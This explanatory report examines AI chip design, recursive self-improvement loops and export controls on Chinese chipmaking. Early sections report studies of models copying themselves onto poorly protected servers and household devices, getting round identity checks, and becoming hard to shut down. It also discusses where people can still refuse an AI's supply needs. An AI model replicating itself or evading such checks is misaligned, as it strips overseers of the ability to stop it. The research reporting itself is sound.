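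Each target had one deliberately simple weakness and no defences. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected much weaker results against a company with even moderate monitoring. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the study's authors, warned in the same article that people may soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI that has copied itself to thousands of computers. Outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* agreed that the ability is real but thought it too early to panic.

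Air and colleagues' results for longer chains help to judge between these views. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. At 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. The number of copies grows only if a typical copy gets that many attempts before someone finds it. That depends on how many poorly protected machines exist and how closely people watch them, and the test covered neither.

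A separate group from the University of Toronto and other institutions built a prototype computer worm around an open-weight model. Clark puts the worm's overall success rate at about 37%, though the researchers supplied ready-made tools for the copying step.

The newest results, which Zhou and Freeman reported in October 2026 in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, come from tests at Anthropic on much cheaper household devices, such as smart ovens and TV boxes. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that these tests left out some security steps. Models with up to 30 billion weights managed many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect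 small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the usual rate.

A model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine types of device. If a small model can already adapt to most of the hardware it encounters, it has even less need to design its own. The copies would be slow and far less capable than a frontier model, and Zhou and Freeman estimate that their number would take days to double. But there would be no central point at which to shut them down. Anthropic, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), advises making devices harder to infect and also preparing for replicators that "are here to stay".

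As these abilities improved, the developers gave them less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic in 2026 removed autonomous replication from the capabilities that trigger its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

### Could AI systems keep making chips without people?

Copies of an AI model running on rented or stolen machines still depend on people to generate electricity and replace failed hardware. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed defining a "self-sufficient AI population" as a set of AI systems, with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

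This demands far more than chip design. Robots would have to repair power lines and data centres to keep the existing copies running. To add more, they would have to mine pure quartz, turn it into wafers, operate and maintain the lithography machines, and construct buildings and power stations. They would also need to find substitutes when a material ran short. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

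The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee in their interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, is about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because their control software is poor, so better AI would quickly make them useful. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have a fine sense of touch and heal when cut, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is uneconomic even if its software is good.

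Some evidence supports Cotra's view. Clark reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed all but one of a set of tasks with a four-legged robot in under ten minutes, although Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its robotics. Nine months earlier, people working with an older Claude model had needed about three hours. But the robot had no hands, and the one task Claude failed, returning a ball to its starting position, is closer to the physical skill Lee has in mind.

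Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough to run a chip factory. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of workers know which settings a particular machine needs, and much of this knowledge isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI systems on this knowledge, because TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet demand. A sufficiently capable system could also learn by trial and error, but this would be slow because it takes six months to get from tape-out to a sample.

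In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects AI systems to direct human workers first, which requires better thinking but not better robots. Fully autonomous robot factories come later, once human labour reaches its limits. A summary of the paper estimates that AI direction alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

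Cotra and Lee both consider some version of this arrangement possible, with people wearing cameras and earpieces and following an AI system's instructions, but they disagree about how many people it would take. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could fill the gaps left by millions of robots. Lee expects a much larger number, because small jobs that only people can do are scattered across the world, such as at a mine in Chile if the factories need material from it.

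Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee does not object. Nobody has done the detailed count Cotra wants of the supply-chain tasks people still perform and how that number changes each year. Without it, both forecasts rest largely on analogies, Lee's with self-driving cars and delivery robots and Cotra's with the rapid automation of office work. Lee's analogies seem the better guide to a supply chain this large, though they come from a time when AI contributed much less to engineering.

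### Where people can refuse

Dependence on people gives them a veto, but it is much firmer at some steps than at others:

| What the AI system needs | Who can refuse | How firm the refusal is |
|---|---|---|
| Process files | The foundry | Firm for the newest processes, absent for SkyWater's public files |
| Masks, wafers and packaging | A few foundries, above all TSMC | Firm against an unknown buyer, weak against an established one |
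| High-bandwidth memory | Three manufacturers | Firm for fast chips, but slow ones can use ordinary memory |
| Boards and racks | Many manufacturers | Weak, because another supplier will usually take the order |
| Software | Almost nobody | Very weak, since models can write most of it |
| Electricity | Utilities and data-centre operators | Firm for large sites, weak for small ones |
| Rented computers | Cloud companies | Moderate, depending on identity checks |
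| Stolen computers | Their owners, if they notice | Weak |

The foundry is the strongest of these for a leading-edge chip, because there are few alternatives and an order takes months. But a foundry deals with a customer and a layout file, so it normally can't tell whether an AI system designed the chip or who will ultimately control it. Proposals to make foundries check have not been adopted. If an AI system worked through a company that already buys chips, every supplier in Jalapeño's chain could approve the order in good faith.

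Electricity has an advantage over the others because chips need it continuously. A foundry can't take back a chip it has delivered, but a data-centre operator can cut the power at any time. This works well for a building that draws many megawatts, but hardly at all for copies of a model spread over thousands of TV boxes.

Identity checks at cloud and payment companies guard the cheapest legal route to more copies, so they matter more at present than anything a foundry does. They are also becoming less effective. Every model failed RepliBench's identity check, but the UK AI Security Institute already expected later models to do much better because image generators were improving. A system that still couldn't pass could pay a person to open the account.

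## Could AI-designed chips speed up AI progress in a loop?

Foundries and utilities could refuse an unknown buyer, but they are glad to serve large AI companies. Those companies could therefore openly run a loop in which better models help design better chips, which then train and run better models. Ricursive Intelligence aims to build such a loop. OpenAI has completed part of one, since its models shrank some of the circuits in the Jalapeño chip, which is about to enter commercial use.

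A feedback loop does not necessarily produce runaway growth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". The outcome depends on how much each turn of the loop adds to the next and how long each turn takes.

### Software, chip technology and factories

In a 2025 research note for Forethought, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and the ways models use computing power. The chip technology loop covers all the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, including new manufacturing processes and chip designs. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more factories and more chips.

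Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by the loops they need. A "software" explosion needs only the first loop, an "AI-technology" explosion the first two, and a "full-stack" explosion all three. The table compares the loops, with delays taken from Ord, Jalapeño's schedule, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

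| Loop | Length of one turn | Forethought's estimate that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Seconds to rewrite the tools around a model, three months or more for a large training run | About 50% |
| Chip technology | About two years for a new design, decades for a successor to today's most advanced lithography | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build and equip a factory | About 80% |

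The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Here, a loop "accelerates" if each step forward takes less time than the one before, so a slow loop could accelerate for decades before anyone noticed much difference. The percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

### When does a loop accelerate?

A short equation captures the main disagreement. Let H be the quality of hardware, for example how many calculations a dollar buys, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it:

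```
yearly growth rate of H  =  c x E^λ x H^(−β)
```

The constant c is the productivity of the research. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, but if λ is 0.5, it raises the rate by only 41%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress gets as hardware improves. If β is 0.5, each doubling of H cuts the growth rate by 29% for the same effort. The economist Charles Jones introduced this equation in 1995 to describe the growth of ideas, and Ord analyses it with the efficiency of AI systems in place of hardware.

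Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed budget. Chips that are twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in step with H, and we can write H in place of E:

```
yearly growth rate of H  =  c x H^λ x H^(−β)  =  c x H^(λ−β)
```

The growth rate rises over time only if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, each doubling of hardware quality raises the growth rate by 23%. If we swap the two values, hardware still improves, but each doubling lowers the growth rate by 19%.

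Few people have tried to measure λ and β separately for chips, but the condition depends only on which is larger, and history gives some evidence about their ratio. For the growth rate to stay constant, E^λ has to rise as fast as H^β, so hardware quality has to double λ/β times for each doubling of effort. Davidson and colleagues call this number r. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Over forty years, that gives:

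```
hardware:  40 years / 2 years per doubling  =  20 doublings
effort:    18 times as many researchers     =  about 4.2 doublings
r  =  20 / 4.2                              =  about 4.8
```

Davidson and colleagues start from a similar figure, about 5. They lower it to 3 by assuming that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, and equipment and materials the rest. They then double it to 6 because better hardware also allows developers to train more capable models, and reduce it to about 4 because the easier ideas are gone. Many experts believe that today's chip technology is nearing physical limits, so Davidson and colleagues allow for a further reduction, but they still expect r to be "comfortably above 1".

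For AI-designed chips, this is probably too optimistic. The historical r mostly reflects smaller transistors, which took decades of laboratory work on materials and machines. Models that write RTL or rearrange blocks work within an existing manufacturing process. Someone who has removed 10% of a circuit can't remove the same 10% again, so improvements on a fixed process should get harder quickly, which means a high β. None of these estimates gives r for design alone, and it could well be below 1.

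### The delay in manufacturing

Even a large r doesn't make a loop fast if each turn takes years. Jalapeño took nine months from first RTL to tape-out, and its partners expected to begin commercial use about 13 months later. If a future model could do the design work instantly, the cycle would shorten as follows:

```
today:           9 months of design + 13 months to deployment  =  22 months
instant design:  0 months of design + 13 months to deployment  =  13 months
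speed-up:        22 / 13                                       =  about 1.7
```

The result depends on where the cycle starts and ends. Counting from OpenAI's first hiring, 16 months before tape-out, the cycle shrinks from 29 months to 13, a speed-up of 2.2. If instead the cycle ends when most of the chips arrive, about two years after tape-out, it shrinks from 33 months to 24, a speed-up of 1.4. AI could also shorten the testing, programming and installation that follow manufacture. But making the masks and wafers and packaging the chips took about six months, so even if everything else were instant, the speed-up would be no more than 3.7 unless the factories became faster.

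Ord describes a 1985 thought experiment in which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, these AI researchers would then run twice as fast, so the second doubling would take one year and the third six months. The doubling times add up to four years, so in theory speed would become infinite by then.

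Suppose instead that only the nine months of design time halve with each generation, while the other 13 months stay fixed. The first generation takes 22 months, the second 17.5 and the third about 15. After four years, two generations are finished. After ten years, seven are finished, compared with five if design had never sped up.

Ord proves more generally that if a loop runs in separate turns, growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the turns shrink towards zero quickly enough, regardless of how much each turn adds. Ord doesn't expect literal infinity, but considers it plausible that growth would speed up while the turns are getting shorter, continue at a faster but steady rate once they can't shrink further, and finally level off. With turns of at least 13 months, the chip design loop would reach the steady stage almost immediately. It could still accelerate if each generation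 brought a bigger improvement than the last, but improvements usually get smaller as a technology matures.

Companies can release chips more often than every 22 months by overlapping generations, and OpenAI was developing its second chip before the first reached customers. But overlapping doesn't shorten the loop, because engineers working on the second chip can't yet use models that benefited from the first.

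A speed-up of 1.7 for chips is also a much smaller speed-up for AI as a whole. Genewein and colleagues assume that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. Multiplied together, these give the growth in "effective compute", the amount of computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it:

```
today:                     1.5 x 2.5 x 3        =  about 11 times a year
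chips improve 1.7x faster: 1.5^1.7              =  about 2.0 times a year
                           2.0 x 2.5 x 3        =  about 15 times a year
```

On these numbers, progress that now takes 12 months would take just under 11. This estimate is on the high side, because it assumes that all hardware progress depends on the design cycle and that more frequent chip generations would each improve as much as before. The same speed-up in algorithms would cut the 12 months to about nine.

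AI could also make each generation of chips better, rather than making it arrive sooner. If performance normally doubles with each generation and AI help raises each new chip's performance by another 10%, hardware improves about 14% faster. A 10% gain across a whole chip would be larger than any gain OpenAI has reported for Jalapeño's circuits.

### Better kernels for chips already installed

New kernels can reach every existing chip within days, with no masks, wafers or construction. Suppose a company has 10,000 accelerators running at half their theoretical speed. If a model rewrites the kernels and raises this to 65%, the company gains as much computing power as 3,000 more chips would provide. Even if chip design were instant, the first better chip would take 13 months to arrive, so nearly all the gains in the first year would come from software of this kind.

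The gains run out quickly, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses kernels as an example of a low ceiling, because a kernel running at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. If each round of work closes half of the remaining gap, the first round raises speed by 50%, the second by 17% and the third by 7%. The practical limit is often lower. Genewein and colleagues warn that memory bandwidth and the connections between chips can leave arithmetic units idle, and a kernel can't make a memory chip deliver data faster than its design allows.

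Better kernels therefore increase computing power once, whereas a shorter chip cycle increases it with every generation. Better kernels can also shorten the cycle slightly. A new accelerator starts with immature software, as Jalapeño did, and if AI tunes that software faster, each new chip becomes fully useful sooner.

Models and training methods have much more room to improve than chips do. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Computing power per dollar, growing 1.5-fold a year, would have increased only 17-fold over the same period.

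### Could software be enough without new chips?

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, concentrate on software for this reason. They argue that a company can put an improved model to work on AI research almost immediately, while better hardware has to wait for "years-long manufacturing and construction cycles". They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, the chips one leading developer already has could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

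Whether that workforce would produce an explosion depends on r for software. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held the research back, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A chip that the AI researchers designed on their first day would take 13 months to reach data centres, and most of that year and a half would have passed by then.

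The argument depends heavily on the condition that nothing else holds the research back. A shortage of chips could, because researchers need them to test their ideas about AI models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, with 10% going to final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grew a hundredfold and the chips for experiments stayed the same, each researcher could run only a hundredth as many experiments. The AI systems would also compete with the experiments for those chips.

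A lot then depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in a large model. If they can, a huge AI workforce can test most of its ideas with little compute and run only the best at full size. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Researchers already extrapolate from small models to larger ones with some success, but certain methods that help a small model do nothing for a big one. Cunningham and colleagues looked for evidence on how well extra researchers can replace experiments, and describe the main study as inconclusive.

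They also estimate how strong the software loop is now. In their model, progress becomes self-sustaining with fixed computing power if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents launched, but think it has been rising. This estimate relies partly on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, so the gap between 9% and 15% could be considerably wider or narrower.

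Genewein and colleagues argue that physical work, such as manufacturing better chips, would slow the loop because it "cannot be sped up arbitrarily." If AI systems did the research and thought much faster than people, they would still have to wait for their experiments, which may become larger as the field advances. Genewein and colleagues don't conclude that progress will stop, because better algorithms can get more out of existing hardware and revenue from AI can pay for more of it.

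On either account, designing new chips plays a limited role in a very fast explosion. If software is enough, most new chips arrive too late to matter. If computing power is the bottleneck, chips matter a great deal, but progress has to wait for factories, and faster design removes only part of that wait. Buying more chips may then help more than improving them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3 times a year. If hardware improves 1.5 times a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give, more than half of that growth comes from spending.

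Chip design could make the biggest difference if the software loop is almost strong enough to sustain itself. In the Forethought note, Davidson and colleagues add the r values of loops that run together. A software loop with an r of 0.8 would slow down on its own, but a chip technology loop that added more than 0.2 would bring the total above 1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a full economic model. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors produces explosive growth within six years.

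This is a serious argument against judging each loop separately. But adding up r values shows only whether progress would accelerate, not how soon, and new chips have to be manufactured before they can contribute. Ord criticises models of this kind for treating feedback as continuous, when some turns of the loop take months or years. Adding a delay of a year or more for chips would probably postpone the explosion but might not prevent it. Ord also cautions that a loop can be dangerous without exploding. If AI made research a constant ten times faster, society would have to absorb a decade of progress every year. The software loop might reach that speed, but the chip design loop is nowhere near it.

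### Two parties deciding whether to start

Companies that worry about recursive self-improvement may still pursue it because they expect a rival to do so. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models this decision as a game between two parties, which could be companies or countries. A party that starts the process gains a benefit of 1. Each start also causes an expected damage of d to both parties. The table gives party A's result first in each cell:

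| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2d, 1 − 2d | 1 − d, −d |
| A waits | −d, 1 − d | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, starting changes A's result by 1 − d, so a selfish party starts whenever d is below 1. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2d. When d is above 1/2, this is less than the 0 each would get if both waited. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when d is between 1/2 and 1, because each party does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. At d = 3/4, for example, both start and each loses 1/2. At d = 3/2, starting is a mistake because it harms the party that does it, whatever the other does.

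The game changes if a second attempt at self-improving AI adds no danger once someone has made the first, perhaps because such AI is either catastrophic or harmless. If both parties start, each then gets 1 − d, which is a loss of 1/2 at d = 3/2. A party that waits while the other starts loses 3/2. Each party now does best by copying the other, so both starting and both waiting are stable outcomes. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too, but both would be better off if neither did.

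The argument "someone else will do it anyway" fits this second version much better than the prisoner's dilemma. It is also a weaker excuse there, because neither party wants to start if it trusts the other to wait. An agreement would need to reassure each party that the other will wait, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would also need penalties. Conitzer thinks the real situation is probably somewhere between the two versions, and doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to estimate d.

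The model has no term for hardware, although Conitzer ran into hardware limits in a small test. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch and then improve it. The system did both with hardly any guidance, but the new language model was poor because so little computing power was available. A leading AI company is far less limited by computing power.

A hardware delay would give each party time to react. A company could start a software loop in private and be far ahead before a rival noticed, but a chip loop takes more than a year per turn and involves orders with foundries and memory makers, which rivals may hear about. In the second version of the game, a party that joins in only after seeing the other start then loses little more than 1/2, instead of 3/2. This makes waiting much less risky, so an agreement to hold back should be easier to keep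 for chips than for software.

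## Would AI design help weaken export controls on chips?

The two parties in Conitzer's game could be the United States and China. Without waiting for an agreement, the United States limits which advanced chips, chipmaking machines and EDA software Chinese companies can buy, and presses its allies to do the same. A company that can't buy Nvidia's best accelerators has to design its own, and a capable AI model could supply some of the knowledge that an inexperienced design team lacks. The model's advice crosses the border as text, so it doesn't go through customs.

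How much AI design would weaken the controls depends on what Chinese companies are short of. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has skilled engineers, but it has too little fast memory and its foundry uses older machines.

### What limits Huawei's accelerators

The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster chips. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony in favour of stricter controls, cites a lower estimate of 1% to 2% of American production.

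High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit. Epoch AI's rough breakdown of Huawei's production shows how little of it comes from Chinese factories:

| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled, plus some smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
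| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

If Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Downing (2026) reported in November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume. Prices reflect the shortage. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) cites Reuters' sources, who say that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, and that HBM on the grey market costs several times what buyers outside China pay.

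Lithography limits the quality of China's chips more than the quantity. The Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, so SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, uses older deep-ultraviolet machines. These can't print very fine lines close together in one pass. SMIC prints some of the lines, then prints others in the gaps, and may need four passes for a single layer. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that wants tighter controls on these machines, cites an estimate that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's and that as few as 20% of the chips work.

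The institute considers the manufacture of processor dies China's most serious bottleneck, while Epoch AI considers memory the bigger one. The two views can be reconciled. By the institute's own estimate, Chinese companies bought about 90 suitable machines in 2024 alone, and China's existing machines can almost certainly print the 1.6 million dies Huawei wants in 2026. But an accelerator also needs memory, and SMIC's dies are worse than TSMC's. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Huawei's Richard Yu conceded in October that extreme-ultraviolet machines remain essential for advanced chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026).

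Huawei's greatest strength is chip design. Its 910C had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, but the 950 has two of about 400, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain defects. The 950PR only processes the user's prompt, which requires less memory speed than generating the answer, so it uses slower memory and leaves the scarce high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT. Engineers need to understand both chip factories and language models to make choices like these. An AI model that suggested such choices would be valuable to a new company, but Huawei's engineers have already made them.

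### How much would better designs add?

Suppose an AI model shrank Huawei's dies by 4.2%, the saving worked out earlier for Jalapeño under assumed block sizes. More dies would fit on each wafer, and a smaller share of them would have a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI uses the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield, which makes D about 0.0026:

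```
400 mm² die:  e^(−0.0026 x 400)  =  35.3% work
383 mm² die:  e^(−0.0026 x 383)  =  36.9% work

working dies per wafer:  (400 / 383) x (36.9 / 35.3)  =  about 9% more
```

Nine per cent more working dies would make each one cheaper, but Huawei could not produce more 950DTs because it would have no high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the extra dies.

A much better design could do more than save area, and comparing Huawei's Ascend 950 with Nvidia's B300 gives a rough upper limit on the gain. The B300 performs 6.75 times as many low-precision calculations per second. Each of its two dies is close to the largest printable size, about 850 square millimetres, and together they have 2.1 times the area of Huawei's. That leaves a factor of 3.2 for everything else, including transistor density, clock speed, power and circuit design. If all of this were due to design and an AI model closed the whole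 gap, Huawei's output in 2026 would rise from just under 4% of Nvidia's to about 12%. The real figure would be far lower, since SMIC's process accounts for part of the 3.2 and slow memory would leave many of the extra circuits idle.

Chip design should matter more as Chinese memory production grows. Counting only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. A design that got 10% more computing out of the same memory would therefore raise Huawei's 2028 output only from about 1% of Nvidia's to 1.1%.

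Companies with less experience than Huawei would gain more from AI design help. Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and others also design AI chips, and a model could save them years of learning. However, they compete with Huawei for the same Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If a better design lets Cambricon sell more accelerators, some of the HBM in those accelerators would otherwise have gone to Huawei, so China's total grows by less than Cambricon's sales do.

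This assumes that Chinese designers have to use Chinese factories. In 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through a shell company, according to Epoch AI, and Feith warns of a possible loophole that would let Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC or Samsung. A company with such access would escape SMIC's limits on density and yield, and the quality of its design would then matter a great deal. AI design help would therefore weaken the controls most when foundries fail to check their customers.

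### Could AI ease the manufacturing limit?

Cutting SMIC's defects by a fifth would produce 23% more working dies of 400 square millimetres, a bigger gain than the smaller die would bring. AI might help reduce defects by tuning the factory's processes. An etching machine, which carves holes and trenches into the wafer, has many settings for gases, pressure, power and temperature, and engineers find good combinations through expensive trials.

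Researchers at Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking machines, tested engineers against optimisation algorithms on a simulated etching process and published the results in *Nature* in 2023. The engineers did better at first, when they had little data, and the algorithms did better at the final fine adjustments. Having an experienced engineer start and an algorithm finish halved the cost of reaching the target. This gain was measured in a simulation of one step among the hundreds in chipmaking, and the algorithms were statistical optimisers, not language models.

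Mask preparation has also become faster in tests. Light blurs fine patterns, so software has to calculate a distorted mask shape that will print as the intended one. Nvidia reported in 2024 that in tests with TSMC its GPU software made these calculations more than 40 times faster, and that generative AI doubled the speed again. SMIC often needs several masks for one layer, so it has even more of these calculations to do. Faster calculation can deliver masks sooner or make more elaborate shapes practical, but it doesn't make the lithography machine print more wafers per hour.

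Chipmakers could also use AI to analyze yield. If the faulty dies form a ring near the edge of every wafer, for example, a model could search the factory's records for the machine that causes the pattern. Neither Epoch AI nor the American Enterprise Institute reports a measured gain from AI at SMIC, for yield or anything else, so any estimate of the effect on Chinese production is a guess.

Such a gain would be most valuable in memory. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* divides the problem into the memory dies, the base die that routes their signals, and the packaging that joins them. A fault in any layer can ruin the stack. If each of eight layers is added successfully 97% of the time, 78% of the stacks work. Raising the success rate to 99% would increase that to 92%, yielding 18% more working stacks from the same memory dies. For the 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM, that would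 mean about 43,000 more, or 3% of Huawei's production in 2026. By 2028, when Chinese makers produce far more HBM, the same improvement would add many more accelerators.

Chip-design help could contribute directly to the base die of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a logic circuit, but someone still has to manufacture and stack the memory dies. *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site すまほん!!, reports that Huawei will present its own HBM design at a conference in February 2027.

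AI seems least likely to provide a quick way around the need for lithography machines. An extreme-ultraviolet machine has more than 100,000 parts and vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce its light. A model could help with simulations and control software, but engineers would still have to build extremely precise mirrors and light sources. Chinese scientists have reportedly built a prototype with parts from older ASML machines, though Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Maintenance may be a more realistic use of AI. The deep-ultraviolet machines in China need specialised service about every six months, often from ASML, and the American Enterprise Institute wants governments to stop that service. A model that helped Chinese technicians diagnose faults would weaken such a ban, though it couldn't supply the spare parts.

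### Processors designed with AI in China

Chinese researchers were early to automated processor design. In 2023 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology reported a processor that its AI system had designed in under five hours. The system learned the circuit from examples of inputs and correct outputs, much as one might infer a multiply-and-add unit from cases such as 10, 3 and 5 giving 25. It did not use a language model. The chip, manufactured in a 65-nanometre process, ran the Linux operating system at a speed the researchers compared with that of Intel's 486SX, a processor from 1991.

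The team's next processor can start several instructions in the same clock cycle, and the team says it is comparable to Arm's Cortex-A53, a phone processor core from 2012. The project, called QiMeng, has since added language models that write Verilog and kernels. Moving from a 1991 level to a 2012 level in about two years is fast progress. But both processors are general-purpose and lack the large matrix units and fast memory of an accelerator, so they are good evidence of Chinese skill in design automation but provide little evidence about Huawei's shortages.

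By 2026 Chinese companies were selling design agents, as Synopsys and Cadence do. Empyrean, China's leading EDA company, says its agents cut one design task from four weeks to one, according to PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026). Speeding up one task fourfold has a much smaller effect on the whole project. If that task takes four weeks of a 40-week schedule, the project still takes 37 weeks.

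NovaSilicon, a startup founded in May 2026, wants teams of agents to carry out complete chip orders. One example is choosing the width and length of each transistor in an analog circuit, which means setting 200 numbers for 100 transistors. Conventional optimisers search through these numbers without any information about what they represent. The company wants to use a language model's knowledge of circuits to rule out combinations that make no physical sense. Sharan and colleagues' experiment with named and anonymous settings gives this idea some support. 新智元's *中国AI突破「造芯方法论」！Agent军团接管芯片设计全流程* (2026), an enthusiastic Chinese article about the company, mentions an order worth tens of millions of yuan from a leading chip company, but no finished chip.

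Chinese engineers can also use open-weight models, some of the best known of which are Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu AI's GLM. An American company can close a customer's account or train its model to refuse, but no outside government or company can switch off an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Qwen has already helped to design the next version of Redwood, and a Qwen model with 27 billion weights runs on a single GPU, so a design team doesn't need a large data centre to use one. If American models refused to help, a Chinese company would therefore lose only the difference in ability between those models and the best open-weight ones. That difference could be large for a complete layout, where even the best agents usually fail, and small for routine Verilog.

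### What did limits on EDA software do?

An AI agent still needs EDA software, because it has to run simulation, synthesis and layout programs to check and finish its work. For years the United States has barred Huawei and some other companies from licensing American EDA tools, and in late May 2025 it briefly extended the ban to all Chinese companies.

Huawei nevertheless produced a 7-nanometre phone chip in 2023, apparently with American software. In *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*, Richardson and Aarne consider three explanations. They think Huawei most likely got the software through shell companies or other intermediaries, but it could also have used a multi-year licence signed before the controls took effect. They consider piracy least likely, because Huawei sells in foreign markets and could be sued there for using stolen software. They estimate that foundries update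 their process design kits about once a month, which makes cracked tools laborious to maintain, though a company with Huawei's resources might manage it. Firms that sell only in China have less to fear from foreign lawsuits, and Kharon, which researches sanctions risks, reports that some Chinese startups use adapted versions of hacked American tools.

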